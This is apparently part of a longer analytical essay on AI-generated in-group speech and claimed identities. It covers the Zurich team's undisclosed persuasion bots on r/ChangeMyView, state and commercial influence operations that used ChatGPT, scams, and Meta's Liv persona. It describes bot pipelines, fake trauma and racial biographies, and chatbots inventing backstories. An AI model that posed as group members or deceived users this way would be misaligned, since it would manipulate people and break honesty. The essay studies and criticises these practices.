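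Another problem is that Roy's characters only debated others in their own similarity group. The most similar group consisted largely of Japanese software engineers of about 30 who practise Shinto, and the least similar one included a Ghanaian fisherman, a Russian AI researcher in Germany and a Nigerian social worker. If the engineers changed their answers more, it could be because they resembled each other or just because models portray Japanese engineers as open to argument. To separate the two explanations, the same engineer would have to hear from both a fellow engineer and the fisherman.

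The score also ignores direction. If *P* is the sceptic's set of answers before the argument, *Q* the set afterwards, and *M* the average of the two, the score is

½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*),

where KL measures how far one distribution lies from another. Swapping *P* and *Q* leaves the score unchanged. A sceptic who comes round to a claim therefore scores the same as one who starts out believing it and gives it up, whichever of these the argument was aiming for. McMahon's five participants who dug in against the mismatched agent would have counted as persuaded.

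In the thesis, Llama 3.1 played the fisherman and argued in Ghanaian Pidgin against a claim that Ukraine's president is a Nazi. It quoted the fisherman's father on judging a man by his behaviour. But the fisherman belongs to the group whose members have almost nothing in common, so none of his listeners shares his background. A simulation like this can suggest ideas with little effort, but testing whether a dialect persuades the people who speak it requires human participants.

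### Undisclosed bots on r/ChangeMyView

The largest test on people took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost four million users. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge the opinion in some way, and a poster whose view changes, even partly, awards the reply a "delta" (∆). These awards form a public record of who persuaded whom.

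Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted replies on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum from accounts run with language models, without telling the users or the moderators. They described the work in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which they later decided not to publish.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet removed posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023. A program then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions.

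In the *generic* condition, the models saw only the post. In the *personalised* condition, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments, and the models used those guesses. In the *community-aligned* condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that won deltas before the experiment, so that it would pick up the forum's style and unwritten rules.

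For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a model compared them in pairs, eliminating one each time, until one remained. A researcher checked that reply, and an account posted it after a delay, usually of about 15 minutes.

The bots also claimed invented identities. The moderators' announcement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database as *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), gives examples of bots posing as a man who had survived statutory rape at 15, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, a patient treated badly by a foreign hospital, and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. A moderator told Retraction Watch that bots wrote "I am a black man" (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of 1,532 of the comments, traces the community's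 anger to bots that claimed professional authority, described personal trauma, or aligned themselves with racial, religious or political groups.

These are cases of claimed membership, which takes no skill in dialect. They also show that an invented identity need not resemble the audience. Direct replies must disagree with the poster, so the "Black man" was probably arguing with someone sympathetic to Black Lives Matter, who might have been any race. His supposed race would make him seem to speak from experience and against his own side, and make him awkward to contradict.

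### What the draft reported

| Condition | Replies that won a delta | 95% confidence interval | Rank among regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99th percentile |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98th percentile |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88th percentile |
| Human replies | 2.7% | 2–3% | |

On this forum, the bots trained on the community's own successful comments were meant to write like successful members, but they won deltas about half as often as the other two kinds of bot, which wrote ordinary model prose. They still won deltas more than three times as often as human commenters.

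The comparison is based on few replies. The published rates are consistent with about 160 posts per condition, or roughly 14 deltas for the community-aligned bots, 27 for the generic ones and 29 for the personalised ones. At those counts, the gap between community-aligned and generic replies is only just statistically significant (p is about 0.04), without correcting for the comparison of three conditions. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 270 posts per condition.

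Personalisation made no measurable difference either. The personalised bots led the generic ones by about two deltas, and the true effect could be anything from 7 points worse to nearly 10 points better. Guessing a stranger's age and ethnicity from old comments may not help much when the stranger has already explained at length what they think.

The human baseline makes the bots look better than a fair comparison might, because it includes every direct reply to a post, even hurried ones, and most replies compete with dozens of others. It is fairer to rank the bots against individual users who made at least 30 comments in the previous year. In that ranking, the personalised bots still beat about 98% of the "experts", users who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

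The team replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it dropped every post that was later deleted. If a bot's reply affected whether a post was deleted, the conditions were no longer comparable. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about one delta for every 13 comments. That rate is lower than the draft's, presumably because the draft counts each post once and the bots often commented more than once.

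A delta also indicates a modest kind of persuasion. Posters on r/ChangeMyView have asked strangers to challenge their views, and they can award a delta for a single good point. Nobody checked a week later whether their opinions had changed.

### What the design cannot separate

The low score of the community-aligned bots doesn't prove that sounding like the audience backfires, because the team changed the model along with the style. The generic and personalised replies came from a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, so the judge could choose among drafts from three models. The community-aligned replies all came from one retrained GPT-4o. Retraining may have made it worse at arguing, and it would have learned favourite arguments, tactics and lengths from the successful comments, as well as a manner of writing. The moderators also complained that using several models made the findings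 hard to interpret.

The style of r/ChangeMyView is also not a dialect. People of many backgrounds go there to debate, so a reply in the forum's style suggests at most that the writer is a regular. Readers could infer much more about someone who used African American English in a Black community's forum, or Spanglish in a Miami neighbourhood group.

The claimed identities are a bigger gap, because none of the three conditions controlled them. The draft doesn't mention the invented biographies or give separate rates for replies with and without one. They might account for much of the bots' success or none of it. They may also have been more common in one condition than another. For instance, a model trained on winning comments could have learned to open with a personal story, and a model told that the poster was a young woman could have chosen a character to suit her.

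The quality of the arguments alone, without voice or biography, could explain the results. *I understand your perspective* (2026), which used discussions from the same forum to simulate debates between its users and models, found that paid raters overwhelmingly preferred model-written replies to human comments that had actually changed someone's mind. It also reports that a reply is more likely to persuade when it matches the social tone of the post, for example by answering conflict with conflict. A bot could match tone in any dialect, and the Zurich conditions did not hold tone matching constant either.

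More effort also went into the bots' replies. Each was picked from 16 drafts in a contest and checked by a person, while a typical commenter writes one draft. The researchers report that the results hold after they adjust for how soon a reply appeared. But they had no comparison group of people with the same resources, so the experiment cannot show how much of the bots' lead came from the extra effort.

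A cleaner test would take the same argument and vary only whether it is written in the group's speech and whether the writer claims to be a member. Comparing the four versions would show the effect of each cue and whether the two work better together. Researchers could run the test on a copy of a forum, with members who have agreed to take part and know that some replies may come from machines. That warning might make readers more suspicious than usual, and the Zurich team gave this drawback as its reason for secrecy.

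### Objections, defence and aftermath

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, as the study plan called for. The moderators filed an ethics complaint and informed the community on 26 April. Their rules forbid undisclosed bots, and they said they would have refused permission if asked. They objected that the team had manipulated people without their consent and had searched their posting histories for personal details. They also said the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" the ethics commission had approved to personalised and fine-tuned ones without going back to the commission.

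Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, was more worried about the forum, and asked whether people there would still trust that they were not talking to bots. That harm falls hardest on the kinds of people the bots pretended to be, such as abuse survivors, who now face readers who know that a bot told a similar story.

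The researchers answered that disclosing the bots would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that posters on the forum ask for arguments against their views. They apologised for breaking the rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject's importance justified it. In the draft they also pointed out that earlier studies mostly used paid volunteers who knew that researchers were watching, and Hölbling and colleagues' review supports this.

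The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without needing to deceive anyone. This is a fair point about consent but a weaker one about evidence. Raters who judge an old thread are not the people the arguments are meant to persuade, so OpenAI's method left a real gap in the evidence for the researchers to address.

The researchers' defence still does not cover the invented identities. The experiment may have required keeping the bots secret, but its three conditions could have run just as well if the models had been told never to invent personal histories. The false biographies were the most harmful part of the study. Because their use was not randomised, the researchers learned nothing from them, and the other results became harder to interpret.

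The University of Zurich gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended the work, telling the moderators that the project yielded important insights, that its risks were minimal, and that the university could not stop publication. Retraction Watch reported that the ethics committee had made recommendations that the researchers did not follow. The university promised stricter review, including coordination with online communities before experiments on them.

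Reddit had removed some of the bot accounts for breaking its terms before the moderators went public, although the draft says that users never suspected AI. It banned the rest afterwards. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the company said it had not known about the experiment until it was over. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the team's conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

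Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers then apologised more fully. They said that they would not publish the results and had permanently stopped using the data. The comments had already circulated, so *How Far Did They Go?* could analyse them a year later. The draft is also still available, in a copy that Retraction Watch saved when the researchers' link stopped working.

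## Influence campaigns that posed as group members

The Zurich researchers invented group members to study persuasion, but governments and marketing firms had long done the same to win political fights. Most of what outsiders know about these campaigns comes from the officials and companies that caught them. Investigators can count a fake account's followers, likes and shares, but they cannot see what its readers came to believe, and no campaign has a comparison group. The cases do show which identities campaigners fake and how many people they reach.

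### Russian accounts that posed as Black activists

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a company in St Petersburg that used Russian government money to post on American social media before, during and after the 2016 presidential election. Its staff ran *sockpuppets*, accounts with false identities, and posed as conservatives, liberals and Muslims, among others. *Russian Twitter disinformation campaigns reach across the American political spectrum* describes how they used each identity to infiltrate groups of real users who shared that identity.

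The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in the second volume of *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* that the IRA had targeted no group of Americans more than Black Americans, according to Roll Call's *African Americans top targets of 2016 Russian info warfare, Senate panel finds* (2019). More than 66% of the IRA's Facebook content contained a term related to race, according to WABE's *Senate Report*, and one page, "Blacktivist", drew 11.2 million engagements (likes, shares, comments and similar reactions). The IRA ran dozens of pages and accounts for Black audiences and only one or two for each other ethnic or religious group, according to Star Tribune's *Russian 2016 influence operation targeted black voters*. The IRA's most popular Instagram account, @blackstagram, had 303,663 followers.

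These totals could simply reflect how much the IRA posted. *Black trolls matter* (Freelon, Bossetta and colleagues, 2022) tested whether posing as Black was itself associated with more engagement. Twitter had released the IRA's tweets to researchers after suspending the accounts, so the counts of retweets, likes and replies were final. The study analysed 5.2 million tweets and separated accounts that posed as Black activists from other left-wing accounts. Presenting as a Black activist was by far the best predictor of engagement, ahead of presenting as a liberal or a conservative. Earlier work had missed this pattern because it put both kinds of account in one category.

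They call the tactic *digital blackface*, a term for non-Black people presenting themselves as Black online, and think the IRA may have been the first to use it for disinformation.

Engagement is still a poor measure of persuasion. People mostly share what they already agree with, so a post against police violence could collect thousands of likes without changing anyone's opinion. The Senate committee thought the campaign was meant to divide the country, and likes don't measure whether readers became more hostile to other Americans. Some of the engagement may also have come from other IRA accounts, which could retweet and reply to each other. Freelon and colleagues made this possibility one of their four research questions.

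Their comparison also cannot isolate the effect of speech, because the accounts that posed as Black activists differed from the fake conservative accounts in name, photograph and topics as well as in writing style. Readers may have responded mainly to the topics. The IRA's accounts show that a claimed Black identity could attract a very large audience, but not that AAE helped to attract it.

### Operation High Five

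IRA staff had to write or find posts by hand. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a campaign that used a model for most of this work, with some of the text in Taglish. The report links the campaign, which OpenAI named "High Five", to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines. When Cabalza (2025) reported the case in *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov't drive*, Comm&Sense had not answered the Philippine Daily Inquirer's request for comment.

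The operators had ChatGPT analyse social media posts about Philippine politics, especially posts about President Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos, and suggest themes for replies. They then asked it for large batches of comments on each theme, usually of ten words or fewer. Most comments praised Marcos or attacked Vice-President Sara Duterte, and some called her "Princess Fiona", possibly after the character in *Shrek*.

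The operation used fake accounts to put its comments in front of people on TikTok and Facebook. On TikTok, it ran five channels that posted the same videos under different captions, and dozens of other accounts replied to those videos. The channels started in mid-February 2025, as the campaign for that year's midterm elections opened. On Facebook, the accounts, which typically had no friends, commented under news reports by mainstream outlets.

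The operators also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and statistics about the campaign, probably for their current client and prospective ones. Some of their other requests were for ordinary commercial marketing, which fits a public relations firm with several clients.

The campaign posted thousands of comments, but no comment that OpenAI found had ten or more replies, likes or shares, and most had none. Its TikTok channels had between 6,000 and 12,000 followers each. Their videos drew from under 100 to over a million views, but the campaign faked comments and may also have faked views.

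OpenAI rates such campaigns on the *Breakout Scale*, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far material spreads beyond the accounts that planted it. Like a retweet count, it doesn't measure whether people believe the material. Category 1 means activity on one platform with no sign of spread. Category 2 means activity on several platforms but little evidence that real people passed the material on. Category 3 means real engagement on several platforms, and Category 4 means that the mainstream media picked the material up. OpenAI put High Five in Category 2.

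The operators wrote in their prompts that they wanted to inundate the comment sections. They posted several hundred comments under one ABS-CBN News report, at most a few percent of the roughly 23,000 it received. Another campaign in the same OpenAI report, probably run from China, managed to do so under its own TikTok video, which contained a false accusation against the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch. The campaign generated 220 comments on the video in English and Urdu. The video displayed 199 comments, so most of them were probably the campaign's own.

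A forum where a program writes half the messages is realistic for a small community but not for a national news page. A neighbourhood group where 30 people comment is much closer to the TikTok video.

High Five's operators probably weren't imitating another group's speech when they used Taglish, since the company is Philippine and its staff presumably speak it. They used the model to produce many comments and deceived readers by presenting each one as the work of a different, unpaid citizen. Ten-word comments are also an easy test of language mixing because they have room for only one or two switches. OpenAI gave no separate figures for English and Taglish comments, so it is unclear whether mixing languages helped.

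### Writing as a group one does not belong to

Other campaigns did claim an identity that their operators lacked. In 2024, accounts run by STOIC, an Israeli political marketing firm, posed as African Americans and as Jewish students, and Iranian operators ran Afro Majority, a website for Black Americans. Like Blacktivist, both claimed membership through a profile or title. That alone is not evidence that anyone imitated AAE, since an operator posing as a student can write in Standard American English.

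The Cantonese comments described in OpenAI's report *Operation "Nine–emdash Line"* (2025) come closer to imitating a community's speech. Most people in Hong Kong speak Cantonese, while mainland China's official language is Mandarin, so a colloquial Cantonese comment is a fairly good sign of a local writer. OpenAI judged that the operation originated in China. Its operators used ChatGPT to write large sets of Cantonese comments, which they posted on X and Instagram. The comments attacked figures in Hong Kong's democracy movement, such as Jimmy Lai, Nathan Law and Agnes Chow, as criminals or traitors.

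The operators also staged an argument. One account wrote that Lai and another activist were "chaos criminals" hiding behind asylum, and a second account from the same network replied that both activists had the courage to speak the truth. To other users, this would have looked like two Hongkongers disagreeing.

Most of the operation's posts received little or no engagement, and often the only replies came from its own accounts. OpenAI rated the operation Category 2. The accounts had stock photographs or default usernames and reused material from older Chinese campaigns. Journalists at Philstar.com, a Philippine news site, independently found part of the network.

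OpenAI did not assess whether the Cantonese would have fooled a Hongkonger. Tens of millions of people in Guangdong, the mainland province next to Hong Kong, also speak Cantonese, so some of the operators may have been native speakers who could judge the comments themselves. The same accounts asked for lists of common Tibetan names, a request OpenAI had seen before from people naming fake accounts.

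OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes an operation whose staff probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors, whose language they shared but whose situation they did not. They had ChatGPT write messages urging a YouTuber to get a former Chinese police officer living in America to expose the country's "dark side". In English, they also posed as Americans from various backgrounds who were angry that data centres had raised their electricity bills. One of their internal reports recommended building believable "daily life personas" on Facebook. OpenAI found little sign that real people engaged with any of it.

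A separate group of accounts in that report asked for short Chinese comments "in a colloquial tone". A colloquial tone alone does not identify a writer's community, because a student in Taipei and a clerk in Beijing both write informally but in different ways.

### Local speech or only a missing accent

Most of the language work in these campaigns was translation. Operators who think in Russian or Chinese used models to produce text that their target audience could read. A campaign imitates a group's speech only if outsiders use a variety that distinguishes the group from other speakers of the same language. OpenAI's reports don't test whether members took the text for their own speech, so they don't show that any imitation succeeded.

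| Operation | What the model wrote | Were the operators outsiders? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Five | Comments in English and Taglish | Probably not | 2 |
| Nine-emdash Line | Comments in Cantonese | Probably, though some may have spoken it natively | 2 |
| Trolling Stone | Articles and comments in Argentinian Spanish | Mostly | Low 4 |
| International Burke Institute | English with no trace of a Russian writer | Yes | Low 3 |

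The strongest candidate for a campaign of this kind is "Trolling Stone", which OpenAI named for its attacks on the Argentinian edition of *Rolling Stone*. The operation defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader whom Argentinian police had arrested. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), most of the users wrote their prompts in Russian, and one, a for-hire operator in Pakistan, wrote them in English. All of them received text in Argentinian Spanish, which other Spanish speakers recognise easily, partly because Argentinians say *vos* for "you" where Mexicans say *tú*. The operation posted this text on Facebook pages that posed as Argentinian news outlets but had administrators in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan.

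This case shows that people with no evident connection to a country can request text in its variety of a language. They may have had help, though, since some of the activity probably originated in Argentina, where a local could have corrected the drafts.

Using the right variety of Spanish did not make the comments effective either. Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions. When the fake accounts replied to *Rolling Stone* posts about music with complaints about Rudnev's treatment, somebody answered "eh????". The complaints were off topic, even if their Argentinian Spanish was perfect. Trolling Stone earned its higher rating because regional news outlets in Argentina published some of its articles.

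In the Burke Institute campaign, Russian operators promoting a supposed think tank in Israel told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue to their origin. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) includes examples of the kind of clue they wanted to avoid. One article on the institute's website, written without OpenAI's models, referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", and Germans called that government the traffic-light coalition after the colours of its three parties. A linked Telegram channel that posed as an American outlet promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

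Correcting mistakes like these keeps a foreign operator from sounding like an outsider without making them sound like a member of any particular group. For many purposes that is enough, because readers of an American website assume that someone who writes unremarkable English is American. Imitating a dialect is worth the trouble only to an operator who wants one community's trust, and it can introduce new mistakes, such as the misplaced habitual *be* in the AAE that GPT-4 wrote for Basoah and colleagues.

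### Hiring the locals

A campaign can also get a local voice by paying local people. Russia's Internet Research Agency recruited unwitting American activists, and sometimes paid them, to stage rallies and spread its material. Russian operators were still paying local people ten years later, when capable language models were widely available.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes "Dark Clark", a Russian campaign in Latin America that aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. The campaign included the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in the region. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, reports that the operators used the name Mia Clark to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. The centre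 published more than 60 articles. Much of this was original research by its employees, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, and the evidence suggests that they did not know whom they worked for.

Those employees lived in the countries whose speech they used, so no model had to imitate it for them. They could also interview experts in person, and they had no lie to keep consistent because they believed the job was genuine. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors.

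The campaign's reach did not come from the researchers, though. Dark Clark is the first operation that OpenAI has rated Category 5, and the rating seems to be based on a forged email. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they posed as the regional education authority and wrote to schools in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) confirms that a Peruvian outlet reported one such event at a school. A Polish news site then covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera.

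The forgery worked by imitating an office whose letters schools usually obey. When the story reached Poland, Polish journalists reported it to Polish readers, so the Russians did not need to pose as Poles. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warned against trusting their claims of success.

Iranian operators in the same OpenAI report relied more on ChatGPT. They invented seven journalists and used it to polish long articles about the U.S.-Iran war and draft the pitches they sent to editors. Roughly a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of these articles. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write authentic-sounding text, which an operation like theirs would have struggled to do a few years earlier.

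The same people also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which allows a rare comparison within one campaign. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2. Both came from the same model and had the same politics, but editors had accepted the articles at real publications that already had readers, including one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

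OpenAI also found that, among the 30 covert campaigns it had exposed in two and a half years, those that placed material in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Some social media posts from a Russian content farm that OpenAI described in February 2026 received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the accounts' popularity.

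Hardly anybody saw the Taglish and Cantonese comments, so their failure is not evidence that in-group speech fails to persuade the people who read it. An operator who posted the same comments from an established community account, either bought or built up over time, would overcome the lack of an audience that stopped High Five.

### Frauds

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes frauds that used models for language, but its accounts of them don't mention dialect or language mixing. Fraud still seems like the obvious commercial use for imitated in-group speech, because a victim may ask fewer questions of a caller she believes belongs to her own group.

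"Date Bait" was a fake dating agency, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. Paid advertisements led them to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. Human operators using ChatGPT then took over on Telegram and pressed the men to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers' messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify these figures. The operation needed to sound Indonesian, but it employed Indonesian speakers, and ChatGPT translated between them and their Chinese-speaking supervisors. OpenAI thought the targeted advertisements were a key reason the scam found its victims.

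In "False Witness", also very likely run from Cambodia, scammers targeted people whom other scammers had already robbed. They invented at least six law firms that offered to recover the money for a fee. They mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages, and sometimes asked for a reply in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer. American English is a national standard, so here it helped hide a foreign writer, much as in the Burke Institute campaign. The lawyer's style is closer to an in-group voice, since lawyers have a recognisable way of writing, but the victims were not lawyers and trusted the profession for its expertise. The scammers backed up the style with a forged New York State Bar Association membership card.

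An earlier scam appealed to shared interests. Its operators looked for American men in their forties who worked in medicine and replied to their Facebook posts about golf. A golfer is more likely to answer another golfer, and a stranger can fake an interest in golf far more easily than a dialect.

Frauds in model-written AAE or Spanglish may still exist, because OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models. An operator could run a small model, like the one that wrote the best Spanglish for Heredia and colleagues, where no company would see the prompts. In one case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without that help.

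## AI characters presented as Black women

The covert campaigns hid that a machine was writing. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was open about this when it gave a chatbot the identity of a Black woman, but the chatbot still caused an uproar.

### Liv

In 2023, Meta created 28 AI "characters" with their own accounts, where they posted pictures and answered messages. They included an alien called Alvin, a retired Black businessman called Grandpa Brian, and Liv, whose Instagram profile read "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies* (Morrow, 2025) reports that the profile was also labelled "AI managed by Meta" and that Liv's photographs, including some of its supposed children at the beach, had a small watermark identifying them as AI-generated. According to PetaPixel's *Meta Purges AI-Generated Facebook and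 Instagram Accounts Amid Backlash* (2025), the profile also had a blue tick, Instagram's badge for verified accounts.

Few people paid attention to Meta's AI characters until the end of 2024, when a company vice-president told the Financial Times that he expected such characters to exist on its platforms much as human accounts do. People then looked for the ones already there. Karen Attiah, a Black columnist, messaged one of them, Liv, on 3 January 2025 and published the conversation in The Washington Post as *I talked to Meta’s Black AI character. Here’s what she told me* (2025).

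Liv greeted Attiah as "gorgeous" and told her to "spill the tea". It gave its name as Olivia Thompson and said it lived in suburban Chicago with a wife and two children. It said its father was African American, from Georgia, and its mother was white, of Irish and Polish descent. When Attiah asked how it celebrated its African American heritage, Liv listed Juneteenth, Kwanzaa, and its mother's famous fried chicken and collard greens, though it had described its mother as the white parent. The model seems to have used stock Black details that didn't fit the family it had just invented, much as other models gave Black narrators the same few hardships.

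In *Facebook Is Creating Fake AI-Powered Black Women While Changing Its Rules*, Al-Sibai describes Liv's AAE as forced. The messages Attiah published contain hardly any AAE to judge. They have some slang, but no habitual *be*, no dropped copula and no negative concord. Liv's claim to be Black rested almost entirely on its profile and life story.

Liv's life story also changed. Another journalist, Parker Molloy, posted that Liv had told her it grew up in an Italian American home and had picked up AAE from its wife. Liv told other users it was Ethiopian and Italian. When Attiah raised the Italian version, Liv called it a "false backstory" that its creators had supplied, and said its real identity was "Black, queer and proud".

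Liv's profile disappeared the same day. Meta told CNN that the characters were an early experiment and that it was removing them because a bug prevented people from blocking them. In NPR's *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'*, Attiah recalled that the profile went blank during their chat but that the messages kept coming.

### What a chatbot knows about its makers

Liv's most widely repeated output was a description of its creators as ten white men, one white woman and one Asian man, led by a "Dr. Rachel Kim". GZERO Media's *Meta wants AI users but maybe not like this* reported that Liv had "disclosed" that none of them were Black.

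A language model writes whatever is likely to come next in a conversation. It can report facts about the people who built it only if those facts were in its training text or in the hidden instructions that define the character, and a company has little reason to include the racial make-up of a team in either. Attiah had asked a Black character on a big technology company's platform how diverse its creators were. Most writing about diversity at such companies is unflattering to them, so a model would probably give an unflattering answer whoever had built it.

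Liv's answers are also inconsistent. The list of twelve has no Asian woman on it, so it probably doesn't include Rachel Kim. Liv also told Attiah that its makers had given it tools for guessing users' backgrounds from their language, and that words like "heritage" and "celebrations" had led it to give her the Black story. In the conversation the Post printed, Attiah used neither word until after Liv had described its parents' races, and Liv used "heritage" first.

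Attiah concluded that the bot had inferred that she was not white. That is possible, since Hofmann and colleagues found that models respond to dialect even when nobody mentions race. It is just as possible that the model made up a new family in each conversation. A handful of chats is too few to tell which explanation is right. Researchers could have tested this by sending Liv the same questions many times in different dialects, but Meta deleted it first.

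Grandpa Brian's account of its origins was easier to check. It told Morrow that its creators had interviewed 100 retirees through a New York nonprofit called Seniors Share Wisdom, which does not exist. It first credited "African American lead developers" and later an Indian American one. It claimed to have been on Instagram since 2020 and to have deceived users for two years, but by January 2025 at least four years had passed since 2020. Under further questioning, it accused Meta of "emotional manipulation" for profit, which Ma (2025), in *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them*, described as "giving away the whole game". The same process that invented the nonprofit also produced this accusation, though journalists had more reason to want the accusation to be true.

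Attiah was more careful, telling NPR that she did not take Liv's claims at face value, though she thought they had "an element of truth" about the technology industry. She also noted in her column that Meta's AI advisory group consisted entirely of white men, which is evidence about Meta that does not depend on Liv's claims. Liv's designers are still unknown because Meta has not identified them.

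### A true label on a false identity

Readers of Liv's profile could learn that Olivia Thompson of Chicago did not exist, but Liv kept falsely claiming to be a Black woman. Claiming membership in a group is the most explicit of the four ways a machine can use that group's voice.

Meta could answer that the label invites users into a fiction. That justifies the wife and children, but it works less well when users who understand the label still believe that Black people shaped the character, for example as its writers or through the experiences of Black mothers. A profile that promises a "truth-teller" and "your realest source" encourages that belief. Grandpa Brian is a clearer case, because a user could know that Brian was a program and still believe that its advice came from the lives of 100 real retirees.

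An "AI" label identifies a character as artificial, but users may also care whose knowledge they are getting. To tell them, a company that uses a character's identity to sell it would have to disclose who wrote the character and what material they drew on.

### Where "digital blackface" comes from

Attiah called Liv *digital blackface*, the term that Freelon and colleagues applied to Russian accounts posing as Black activists. The term alludes to nineteenth-century American minstrel shows, in which white performers darkened their faces and caricatured Black people. Joshua Lumpkin Green used it in a 2006 master's thesis about video games. It became widely known in 2017, when the critic Lauren Michele Jackson wrote in Teen Vogue about white people who use clips of Black people as reactions online.

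Later writers have broadened the term. The journalist Kemi-Olivia Alemoru, quoted in a University of Edinburgh course blog, defines it as benefiting from closeness to Blackness online without having to be Black. Her example is FN Meka, a virtual rapper that Capitol Records signed and then dropped. In her column, Attiah also criticizes companies for using imitations of Black speech to keep people on their platforms while Black creators remain underpaid.

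The term fits some cases much better than others, and it fits the food-benefit videos of late 2025 very well. As a government shutdown threatened the programme that helps poorer Americans buy groceries, AI-generated videos spread showing Black women illegally selling their benefits. Fox News reported the videos as real before correcting its story.

Liv's persona was meant to appeal to users, but viewers could believe the women in these videos without liking or trusting them, because the women were confessing to misconduct and people rarely suspect a stranger of inventing her own. The videos also did not have to convince Black viewers, who may have been quicker to notice that something was inauthentic. Like Mock Spanish, the videos drew on a stereotype that the audience already held, and they harmed the real women who receive food benefits.

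A label like Liv's would give little protection here. It was on the profile, so it would not appear when people download, crop and repost a video.

In *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women*, Hill (2026) reported in June that both platforms were taking steps to remove AI influencers that appeared to use Black women's content without consent. Those steps don't address the harder case of a company that did get consent.

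### Emma

On 9 November 2026, the Seattle company Nuance Labs released Emma, a video avatar that looks like a young Black woman and reacts while the user is still talking. Three former Apple researchers founded the company in 2025. It raised $50 million in September 2026, according to Schlosser (2026), in *Seattle’s Nuance Labs raises $50M to give AI models human expression*. Nuance Labs' *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) reports that, over 1,785 questions, the timing of the system's replies overlapped with that of human speakers in recorded conversations 89% of the time, against 35% for the next closest system. The company says early users found Emma both amazing and a little unsettling.

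Emma's face and voice belong to Courtney Goffney, a 29-year-old actress and dancer who licensed them. *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral* (Skinner, 2026) reports that Goffney told Newsweek she won the part through an audition and was happy to be the person Emma is based on. *Emma AI and Digital Blackface* (Jalloh, 2026) adds that, by the company's account, it considered more than 200 performers, and that Goffney chose the name Emma.

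Emma's design avoids most of Liv's problems. Nuance Labs promises that Emma will never claim to be human, and it refuses outside developers' instructions to make Emma do so. It also gives Emma a single fixed personality. Goffney said in a TikTok video that she had asked for limits on Emma's discussion of topics including race, religion and politics. Emma is "clearly Black", she said, but "she is not going to talk about that with you".

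Emma therefore conveys a Black identity through a face and a voice, without an invented childhood. Nuance Labs advertises Emma's timing, gaze and temperament, but not dialect. This is close to the combination that AAE speakers liked best in Finch and colleagues' small spoken test, a Black voice with standard wording, though they only heard a voice.

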